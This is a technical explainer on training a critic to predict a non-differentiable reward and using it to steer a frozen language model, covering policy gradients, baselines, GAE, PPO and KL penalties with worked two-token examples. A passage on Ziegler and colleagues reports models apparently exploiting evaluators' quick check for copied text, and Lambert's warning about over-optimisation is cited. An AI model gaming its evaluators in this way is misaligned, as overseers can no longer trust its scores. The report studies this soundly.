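# Training a critic on a non-differentiable reward to steer a frozen language model

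## Text generation as a series of choices scored at the end

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers often want the text to have a property that a separate program can score, such as a summary's faithfulness to its article or the absence of insults in a reply. One way to get such text is to train a second network, a critic, to predict from an unfinished text what score the finished text will receive. During generation, the critic's predictions shift the language model's probabilities towards continuations that should score well. Engineers call the language model frozen because its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. The idea of a critic comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

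The score is called the reward, and whatever computes it is called the reward model. The reward model may be a classifier that estimates how toxic a comment is, a model of human preferences between answers, or a short program that checks the result of a sum. Each takes a finished text and returns one number. Usually, no gradient passes from that number back to the language model to indicate which way to adjust each weight, in which case the reward is non-differentiable.

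### One token at a time

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically between 32,000 and 128,000 of them according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the model again on the result. Generation stops when the draw comes up with a special end token, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

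$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Because each step is a random draw, two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts with very different scores.

Reinforcement learning usually describes such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to the next, and rewards along the way. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token appended. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the end token arrives and the reward model scores the finished text. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so a language model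 is already a policy before any reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete text sampled from the policy and then scored.

Text generation is in some ways an unusually simple decision process. Appending a token to a text has exactly one outcome, whereas a robot pushing a cup could move it to any of several places. There is also no reason to discount later rewards, as much of reinforcement learning does, because each text is finite and has only one reward.

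A reply of two hundred tokens gets a single reward at the end, which does not show which tokens earned it. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of temporal credit assignment and attributes slow and unstable learning to it. Treating the whole response as a single action avoids the problem, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that many implementations do this. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit. The simplification works for training a model on complete texts, but not for steering one mid-sentence, because a one-step problem has no unfinished texts whose reward a critic could predict.

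### Value, action value and advantage

Suppose somebody stops a language model halfway through a reply and lets it complete the same half-reply ten thousand times, scoring every result. The average score approximates the value of the half-reply: the expected final reward if a given policy $\pi$ continues from the text so far. Writing $s$ for the text so far and $R$ for the final reward,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s].$$

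The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same average with one constraint: the next token must be $a$, and the policy continues freely after it. The advantage is the difference between the two,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

and it measures how much better a token turns out than the value expected before the draw.

When the reward can only be 1 or 0, for a right or wrong answer, the value is the probability of eventual success. Every token in a response shares the same final reward, but the value can change sharply within a line. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) estimated this probability at several points in a model's mathematical reasoning by sampling continuations from each point. The estimate fell by 0.992 when the model falsely claimed that an equation's only solution was x = 0, and rose by 0.430 after a correct counting step.

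A two-token example makes the arithmetic plain. The first token is A with probability 0.3 or B with probability 0.7. A second token then finishes the text. After A, the reward is 0.9 or 0.5, each with probability 0.5. After B, it is 1.0 with probability 0.2 and 0.2 with probability 0.8. There are four possible texts:

| Finished text | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, better ending | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 |
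| A, worse ending | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.5 |
| B, better ending | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1.0 |
| B, worse ending | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.2 |

The values follow by working backwards from the end:

- V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- V(B) = 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36
- V(start) = 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.462

The average of the rewards in the table, weighted by their probabilities, is also 0.462. The advantage of A is 0.70 − 0.462 = 0.238, and that of B is 0.36 − 0.462 = −0.102. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages cancel (0.3 × 0.238 = 0.7 × 0.102 = 0.0714). Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, point out that the average advantage of a model's own choices is always zero, so a better policy has to move probability from tokens with negative advantage to tokens with positive advantage.

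In the table, the single best text, with a reward of 1.0, begins with B, the token with the lower value. B has a lower value because the model rarely produces the good ending from there. Under a policy that always chose the better ending, B would have a value of 1.0 and A only 0.9. A value therefore always depends on the policy that generates the rest of the text. For a frozen model, the relevant policy is usually the base model, meaning the pretrained or fine-tuned language model that generates the text. Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the value under the base model, although an asterisk in reinforcement learning more commonly marks the value under the best possible policy.

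### Why a token's action value is the value of a longer text

In general, an action value has two parts: the reward received at once, plus the value of the next state, averaged over all the states that the action might lead to. For the robot and its cup that average can be hard to work out. For text both parts shrink. Before the end there is no immediate reward, and there is only one possible next state. What remains is

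$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s \oplus a),$$

where $s \oplus a$ is the text $s$ with the token $a$ added. In the example, the action value of choosing A at the start is just V(A), or 0.70.

The end token needs separate treatment because nothing follows it. Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a finished text as its reward, so the equation holds through the last step. Han and Hu instead assign the reward to the end token itself and set the value of the state after it to zero. Both conventions give the same action value.

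Because of this identity, the critic can learn values rather than action values, so it needs only one output, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A network that learned action values directly would need a separate output for every token, and Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) note in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that existing methods for doing so work poorly with tens of thousands of possible actions. The drawback of the critic is that it requires more computation during generation. To compare twenty candidate tokens, it has to evaluate the text so far twenty times, each time with a different candidate added.

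### What a critic is

A real language model has too many possible continuations for anyone to compute values exactly. A critic is a network that approximates them. It is easy to confuse with a reward model, and the two often share an architecture. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) define a reward model as mapping a prompt and a complete response to a score, and a critic as mapping a prompt and a partial response to an estimate of the score to come. In the example, a reward model could return 0.9 for the complete text that begins with A and ends well, but only a critic could return 0.70 for A alone.

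Most critics in language modelling have provided a baseline for rewards during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the usual arrangement, in which the training procedure subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual reward and reinforces the attempt if the difference is positive. Steering instead uses the critic's predictions to rank the tokens that might come next.

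Cao and colleagues use "critic" in another sense, for a language model that evaluates another model's output in words. In their sentiment experiment, the critic marks positive and negative stretches of a text, and a rule converts the marks into extra rewards of +1 or −1 for the tokens involved. This critic evaluates existing text and does not predict what a finished text will score. In the rest of this report, "critic" means a network that predicts the final reward as a number.

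### Staying near the base model

If reward were all that mattered, the best policy in the example would choose A every time, or, if it could also control the endings, B followed by the better ending. In practice developers also limit how far the new policy departs from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single next token, with base model $\pi_0$ and new policy $\pi$, it is

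$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the base model is zero when their next-token distributions agree, and it grows as the new policy puts weight on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. The divergence for whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the new policy produces.

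With natural logarithms, and with the endings left alone, the example gives these figures:

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (base model) | 0.462 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0.666 | 0.794 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 1.204 |

Reward rises most per unit of divergence close to the base model. The first step adds 0.068 to the reward and 0.087 to the divergence, while the last adds half as much reward and nearly five times as much divergence.

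There are two reasons to keep the policy close to the base model. First, a preference model only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that optimising hard against such a proxy leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. Second, the base model's probabilities encode its grammar and general competence, which the reward may not measure. Mudgal and colleagues expect a policy that drifts too far to do worse on other measures of quality, and they limit their comparisons to divergences below 10 because they regard larger ones as significant overfitting.

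Some direct evidence for the second reason comes from models whose weights did change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much old ability the model had lost. A quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. It estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference. Both papers also compute the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base model to the new one.

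It is less clear how much of this applies to a frozen model. A frozen model cannot forget in the sense these experiments measured, because its original behaviour returns when the steering stops. During steering, however, the text comes from altered probabilities and can lose quality in much the same way. This is still a reason to keep those probabilities close to the original model's, but the published forgetting figures should not be used to predict the effects of steering.

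### Three ways to raise the reward

Somebody with a base model and a reward model has three broad options. The first is to change the weights so that the model produces high-scoring text more often. Generation then takes no more computation than before, but a different reward, or a different balance between rewards, generally means more training. The second is to leave the weights alone and use a critic to reweight the next-token probabilities during generation. This adds computation at every token, but the user can adjust the strength of the steering for each request. Han and colleagues stress that this method requires only the base model's output probabilities, so it can work on a commercial model with private weights if the owner exposes those probabilities. The third option is best-of-K, which samples K complete texts, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs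 no training beyond the reward model, and in the two-token example even K = 2 raises the expected reward from 0.462 to about 0.630. But it multiplies the computation needed for generation by K, and the user sees nothing until all K texts are complete.

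## Learning from a reward that gives no gradient

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. A program works backwards from the final score through every operation that led to it, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the score, and adjusts the weights to improve it. This requires that a small change in the input to each operation make a small change in its output. At least one operation between a language model's weights and the reward for its text does not meet this requirement.

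### Where the gradient stops

The random draw of each token often blocks the gradient, even when the reward model is differentiable. A toxicity classifier, for example, is usually a neural network, and anyone who has its weights can compute how its output responds to small changes in the vectors that represent its input.

In the two-token example, where A has probability 0.3, a program can draw the first token by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing A if the number is below 0.3. Suppose the number is 0.2. Raising A's probability to 0.31 doesn't change the token, the text or the reward, so the derivative is zero. If the number had been 0.305, the same change would have switched the token abruptly from B to A, and there is no derivative at such a jump. "Non-differentiable" is therefore a slightly loose term, since the derivative exists away from the jump, but a derivative of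 zero is as useless for training as none. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (2022) points out that choosing the largest of several numbers is differentiable almost everywhere, with a gradient of zero, but still calls it non-differentiable.

The reward averaged over many texts has a useful gradient, though differentiating any single text will not reveal it. If p is the probability of A, the expected reward is 0.36 + 0.34p, which rises smoothly with p.

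There are often other obstacles to using a reward's gradient. The reward model may split text into different tokens from the language model's, so that a small change to one model's token has no counterpart in the other's. A commercial classifier may return only scores through its interface. A rule that checks a sum has no gradient, and neither does a human judge. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give its lack of a derivative as one reason why training on it directly is hard. Developers may also ignore the derivative when the classifier is differentiable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model against a sentiment classifier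 that was itself a neural network, but their algorithm used only the classifier's score.

### Ways round the break, and what they cost

One way to restore the chain is to replace the hard choice of a token with a soft one. A language model first computes a logit, or raw score, for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits and taking the largest result is equivalent to drawing a token from those probabilities. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) uses a softmax in place of that last step:

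$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\theta + G}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\theta$ holds the logits, $G$ the Gumbel noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The result is a blend of tokens that approaches a single token as $\tau$ falls to zero. In the "straight-through" version, the program generates with the real token but pretends, on the way back, that it used the blend.

The gradient is then computed from a slightly different calculation than the one that produced the reward, so it is biased. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance. The method also multiplies by the derivative of the reward with respect to the token, so it cannot work when the reward comes from a rule or a human judge.

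Ranzato and colleagues tried a cruder relaxation, feeding each step a weighted blend of the previous step's most probable words. On German–English translation it scored 17.77 BLEU, against 17.74 for ordinary supervised training and 20.73 for their reward-based method. On summarisation and image captioning it scored lower than the supervised model. This is weaker evidence against relaxation than it looks, because the blended model was trained only to predict the next word, not on BLEU.

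Another way is to attach the classifier to the language model's internal activations, which are continuous, instead of to the text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM, 2019) does this with classifiers as small as a single layer. At each token, PPLM computes one gradient to make the desired attribute more likely and another to keep the text probable under the original model. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) explains that the sum of the two gradients changes only the stored activations for the text so far, not the model's weights.

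PPLM thus steers a frozen model without reinforcement learning. However, it needs access to the model's internals and requires backward as well as forward passes during generation. It can also make the text worse. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a second language model. On a sentiment task, PPLM had a perplexity of 142.11, against 11.91 for the unsteered model, and raised the share of positive texts only from 0.57 to 0.60. On a topic task, PPLM's perplexity was 62.66, against 14.06 for the unsteered model, though Kim and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper.

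### A gradient from reward values alone

Policy-gradient methods leave the reward undifferentiated and work on the average instead. With $\theta$ now standing for all the weights of the policy, the expected reward for a prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own texts:

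$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \right].$$

A program can estimate this by sampling a text and multiplying its reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a neural network, a rule or a person. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ the score function, and the estimator is known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, the name Williams gave it in 1992. In effect, the model trains on its own text as if it were a correct example, and the reward scales each update.

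For the two-token example, let $\theta$ be a single logit for A, with B's logit fixed at zero and the endings left alone. The probability of A is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.3 when $\theta$ is about −0.85. The true gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,[V(A) - V(B)] = 0.21 \times 0.34 = 0.0714.$$

The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.7 if the draw is A and −p = −0.3 if it is B. A single rollout therefore gives one of four estimates: 0.63 or 0.35 for the two texts beginning with A, and −0.30 or −0.06 for the two beginning with B. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0714, which equals the true gradient, but their variance is about 0.087, so a single estimate is typically off by about four times the size of the gradient. Every text beginning with B gives a negative estimate, so seven rollouts in ten would lower the probability of A, even though A is the better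 token.

### Subtracting a baseline

In the example, all the rewards are positive, so each rollout makes its own first token more likely, even when the reward was lower than expected. Training favors the right answer only because better tokens get larger increases. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward fixes this.

The subtraction leaves the average untouched. For any baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the text so far but not on the token about to follow,

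$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting any baseline $b(s)$ therefore adds no bias to the gradient estimate, though a poor choice can increase its variance.

With V(start) = 0.462 as the baseline, the variance in the example falls from 0.087 to about 0.016. Only rollouts in which B happens to get its good ending still point the wrong way. A baseline of 0.598 would reduce the variance further, to 0.012, so the value function is not quite the best choice. It comes close in general, since Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

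GRPO, a method now common in language-model training, uses the average reward of several rollouts from the same prompt as the baseline. A critic can instead estimate a separate baseline at every token. However, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic adds variance, compared with a simple average, when its errors vary more than the true values do.

### Letting the critic replace the reward

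Much of the remaining noise comes from the endings. Whether A is a good first token depends on what usually follows it, and the ending of a single rollout is weak evidence of that. If the exact value, V(A) = 0.70 or V(B) = 0.36, replaces the sampled reward and the baseline stays at 0.462, the variance drops to about 0.004 and every rollout pushes in the right direction.

In this role, the critic's prediction for the text *after* the chosen token depends on that token, so it is no longer a baseline and the proof above does not cover it. Any error in the prediction passes into the gradient. Suppose the critic estimates V(A) as 0.50 instead of 0.70, and everything else stays the same, including the constant baseline. The average gradient becomes 0.21 × (0.50 − 0.36) = 0.0294, less than half its true size.

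| Multiplier of the log-probability gradient | Average gradient | Variance of one rollout | Rollouts pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.0714 | 0.087 | 70% |
| Reward − 0.462 | 0.0714 | 0.016 | 14% |
| Exact next-state value − 0.462 | 0.0714 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Same, but with V(A) wrongly at 0.50 | 0.0294 | 0.000003 | 0% |

The wrong critic has by far the lowest variance in the table, so someone who judged only by how noisy the updates are would pick it as the best of the four.

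How much this matters depends partly on how many rollouts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use the standard decomposition of the mean squared error of an averaged gradient,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{B},$$

where $B$ is the number of independent rollouts. The wrong critic has a squared bias of 0.042² ≈ 0.0018, and no amount of sampling removes it. The reward with its baseline has an error of 0.016/B. Up to nine rollouts, the wrong critic gives the more accurate gradient on this measure, and from ten upwards the sampled reward does. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the more harmful of the two for this reason, since training on a biased gradient can settle on a poor policy, or fail to settle, even with unlimited data.

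A gradient that is too small may do little damage because, as Wei and colleagues observe, common optimisers follow a gradient's direction and are largely unaffected by its size. With a single logit, the direction changes only if the critic ranks the tokens wrongly. If it had put V(A) at 0.30, below V(B), the average gradient would have been −0.0126, and training would have steadily favoured the worse token. A language model has billions of weights and a critic makes different errors at different tokens, so the direction can be wrong even when the critic ranks the tokens correctly.

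### Mixing predictions with the actual reward

Most actor-critic methods choose a point between trusting the critic completely and waiting for the final reward. The usual tool is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. It begins with the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

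Here $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of the value and $r_t$ is the reward for the current token, which as before is zero until the last one. The value after the last token is zero. GAE then adds up the present change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage is the next change in the critic's prediction, which has low variance but carries the critic's errors. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

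A text that begins with A and ends well earns a reward of 0.9. With exact values, the prediction rises by 0.70 − 0.462 = 0.238 at the first token and by 0.9 − 0.70 = 0.20 at the second. The estimated advantage of A is 0.238 with λ = 0, 0.338 with λ = 0.5, and 0.438 with λ = 1. If the critic again puts V(A) at 0.50, the two changes are 0.038 and 0.40, which still add up to 0.438, so the error cancels at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 the average gradient would be 0.0693, close to the true 0.0714.

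That loss is small only when texts are very short. Wei and colleagues point out that, for a fixed λ below 1, the actual reward counts for less at early tokens as texts grow longer. In a 200-token reply with λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, in the first token's advantage. Almost everything the actor learns about its opening words then comes from the critic's predictions.

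### The actor-critic loop and PPO

In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and the two networks learn in alternation:

1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The critic predicts a value at every token, and GAE converts the predictions and the rewards into advantages.
4. Gradient steps make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
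5. The critic trains on the same responses, to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

The next round begins with the changed language model, whose values differ slightly from those the critic has just learned. Lambert counts a policy and a reward model as the minimum for training on human feedback, so the critic is an additional network to store and train.

Rollouts are expensive, and it is tempting to take many gradient steps on each batch. The trouble is that the advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, and they become misleading as the weights move away from it. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits how much the policy gains from moving. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the batch was written. PPO maximises the average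 of

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where clip holds the ratio within the given range and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If A had probability 0.3 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once its probability reaches 0.36. If other updates have instead pushed A down to 0.2, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the full gradient remains to bring it back up. The limit is soft, since nothing forbids a larger change.

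The 2017 paper tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with $\epsilon$ = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. These results give a reason to limit policy updates, but they are little evidence of how a language model would behave without a limit, because the policies were tiny networks controlling simulated bodies.

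### From translation scores to human preferences

Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to recurrent networks, the standard text generators in 2015. Training from random weights did not converge in a reasonable time, because a network choosing at random among some ten thousand words almost never produces a sentence worth reinforcing. Their method, MIXER, started from an ordinary supervised model and applied the reward only to the last two or three words of each sentence, then extended it step by step towards the beginning. For the REINFORCE baseline, they used a linear predictor of the final reward that took the network's internal state as input, which is already close to a critic. They did not let the predictor's training error change the main network, to prevent feedback between the two.

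MIXER beat supervised training by 1 to 3 points on translation, summarisation and captioning. It was also an early case of a model improving on its reward while getting worse on another metric. After training on ROUGE, a word-overlap measure for summaries, it scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16.

In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a full critic that output a value for every word in the vocabulary at once. The actor's gradient could then cover all possible next words instead of only the sampled one. In the two-token example, this would give 0.21 × 0.70 − 0.21 × 0.36 = 0.0714 on every rollout, with no sampling noise from the first token. The critic was used only during training, so it could also take the correct translation as an input, which is not available to a critic that steers generation.

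Bahdanau and colleagues expected lower variance but significant bias, because the critic was imperfect and learned at the same time as the actor. They also worried that two networks training on each other's outputs could form a dangerous feedback loop. So they first trained the critic on samples from a fixed actor, then trained both together. They still needed slowly updated copies of both networks to keep the targets from shifting too quickly, and joint training did not work at all without the slow copy of the critic. The critic also sometimes gave very high values to words the actor almost never chose, so they had to add a penalty that pulled its predictions towards their mean.

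The results do not clearly favour either use of the critic. On a small German–English dataset, when the model chose the most probable word at each step, supervised training scored 19.33 BLEU, the full actor-critic method 21.66, and REINFORCE with the same kind of critic used only as a baseline 22.24. On a much larger English–French dataset, the full method scored 30.85 and the baseline version 29.83, both with some supervised training mixed in. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisy gradients had helped on the small dataset by discouraging the model from memorising it, which would make the large dataset the fairer test.

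Ziegler and colleagues moved from word-overlap measures to human judgement. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and used PPO to optimise GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, against it. To keep the text coherent they trained on

$$r(x,y) - c\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's output and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the second term is $c$ times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$. The penalty itself depends on the weights being trained, but that adds nothing to the average gradient, for the same reason that a baseline does not.

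With 5,000 human comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. They also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one trained on the automatic sentiment classifier, which suggests that the learned reward came closer to what the evaluators wanted. Summarisation was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Evaluators rated the results above human-written reference summaries but not above the article's first three sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting the evaluators' habit of checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Training against a learned reward remains the usual practice, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) still describes policy gradients as the standard way to do it,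 with PPO and GRPO among the main examples.

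## Deciding whether to freeze the language model

Bahdanau and colleagues worried that an actor and a critic training on each other's outputs would reinforce each other's mistakes. Freezing the language model prevents this because only the critic learns. Kim and colleagues say that the critic's training is stable and efficient when the language model is frozen. Han and colleagues hypothesize reasons for this to explain why actor-critic training often ends with lower rewards than best-of-K sampling.

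### The trouble with training both at once

In joint training, the critic's learned values go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose that in the two-token example, training makes the good ending after B more likely. Once that ending's probability passes 0.625, V(B) has risen from 0.36 to above 0.70, and B is the better first token, provided the probabilities of the endings after A haven't changed. A critic that still predicts the originally correct 0.36 for B now ranks the two tokens in the wrong order.

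The error then enters the policy's updates, and the changed policy generates the next texts the critic is trained on. If the critic overrates a token, the policy picks it more often, and the critic tends to correct itself because the rewards are lower than it predicted. This correction is weaker for an underrated token because the policy rarely picks it. Once the probability of B has fallen to 1%, only about five rollouts in a batch of 500 begin with B, so the critic has little data to learn from if B has improved.

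Han and colleagues add that actor-critic methods are known to work poorly under constraints such as a limit on the KL divergence. In their summarisation experiment, the size of the KL penalty affected PPO more than any other setting, and they had to do a separate training run for each of the three sizes they tried.

Their evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. On a set of chat dialogues, they tried three implementations of PPO and more than twenty combinations of settings, and training remained unstable. When they rewarded PPO for three qualities of a summary at once, the policy swung between them and finally collapsed on one. A moving critic could explain both results, but so could a bad learning rate or an awkward reward. Joint training also works in some cases. In Kim and colleagues' sentiment experiment, PPO produced positive text slightly more often than steering did, at nearly the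 same perplexity.

### What freezing fixes

Freezing the language model gives the critic a fixed function to learn, the value under the base model. A developer can sample and score the rollouts once, then train the critic on them by ordinary regression, and the critic's mistakes can't alter the data. Freezing also makes the critic easier to check. Han and colleagues had the base model complete partial responses ten times each and used the average rewards to choose between learning rates. If the language model were trained jointly with the critic, those averages would start to go out of date at the next update.

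"Stability" can mean that training converges, that repeated runs give similar results, or that the text stays good. Freezing helps most with convergence, because regression on fixed data is among the best-understood problems in machine learning. It probably also makes repeated runs more similar, but there is little published evidence for this. Han and colleagues repeated their chat comparison with three random seeds per method, which is too few to show how often a run fails.

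Freezing the model prevents lasting damage to its fluency, but steering can still lower the quality of its text while it is on. Han and colleagues tested a chat model on medical questions unrelated to the reward. Accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.1% with steering on, and to 25.9% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Strong steering can do more harm. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that pushing hard with the usual kind of critic made a model worse at school arithmetic than it was without steering.

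Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, also attach a separate module to a frozen model for stability, but by stability they mean that the model should apply the same ethical standards in every context. "Value" in their title refers to human values, and the module does not predict a reward.

### One step of improvement

Steering multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by a factor that grows with the critic's prediction:

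$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta V(s \oplus a)},$$

where β is the steering strength. If V is the value under the base model, the critic's prediction assumes that the base model will write everything after the candidate token unaided. In fact the steering continues to the end of the text. The critic therefore underrates openings from which a steered model could do well.

In the two-token example, very strong steering by the base model's values produces the text worth 0.9 instead of the one worth 1.0. In a starker case from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The other gives 1 with probability 0.05 under the base model and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.05. Stronger steering makes the first branch more likely, although a policy that accounted for its own later choices would take the second and get a reward of 1.

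In reinforcement learning terms, steering the frozen model with the critic is a single step of policy improvement. If the critic is accurate, the steered policy receives at least as much reward on average as the base model. A second step would need the values of the steered policy, which the critic has not learned.

Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless derive the formula above as an optimum, as do Han and colleagues. Mudgal and colleagues' theorem is correct for their objective, which weighs the next token's advantage against the KL divergence at that token and assumes that the base model writes the rest of the text. Han and colleagues claim the same solution for the reward and divergence of the whole text. Their derivation optimises the choice at one position but ignores how that choice affects later ones, which is why Zhou and colleagues' example contradicts their claim. Han and colleagues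 assume that the model needs only a small change, in which case the omission matters little.

There is a value that does account for the later steering, and a frozen model is enough to estimate it:

$$V^{*}_{\beta}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta R} \mid s\right].$$

The average is still over texts the base model generates, but high rewards get more weight. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) applies the formula to whole prompts and notes that the value can be estimated by sampling several responses from the base model. Zhou and colleagues apply the formula at every token. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this value differs from both the ordinary value and the value under a policy optimized only for reward, because it subtracts a penalty for later departures from the base model.

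For the two-token example it gives:

| Steering strength β | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

B overtakes A when β reaches about 9.4. Below that, the ordinary values rank the tokens correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. At β = 5, steering by the ordinary values gives A a probability of 70%, whereas the best balance of reward and divergence gives it 41%.

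So the objection is to the usual choice of average, and the argument for a fixed target still holds. But the better average is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the rare texts with high rewards. In Zhou and colleagues' example, there is a 36% chance that twenty rollouts down the risky branch all miss the reward of 1.

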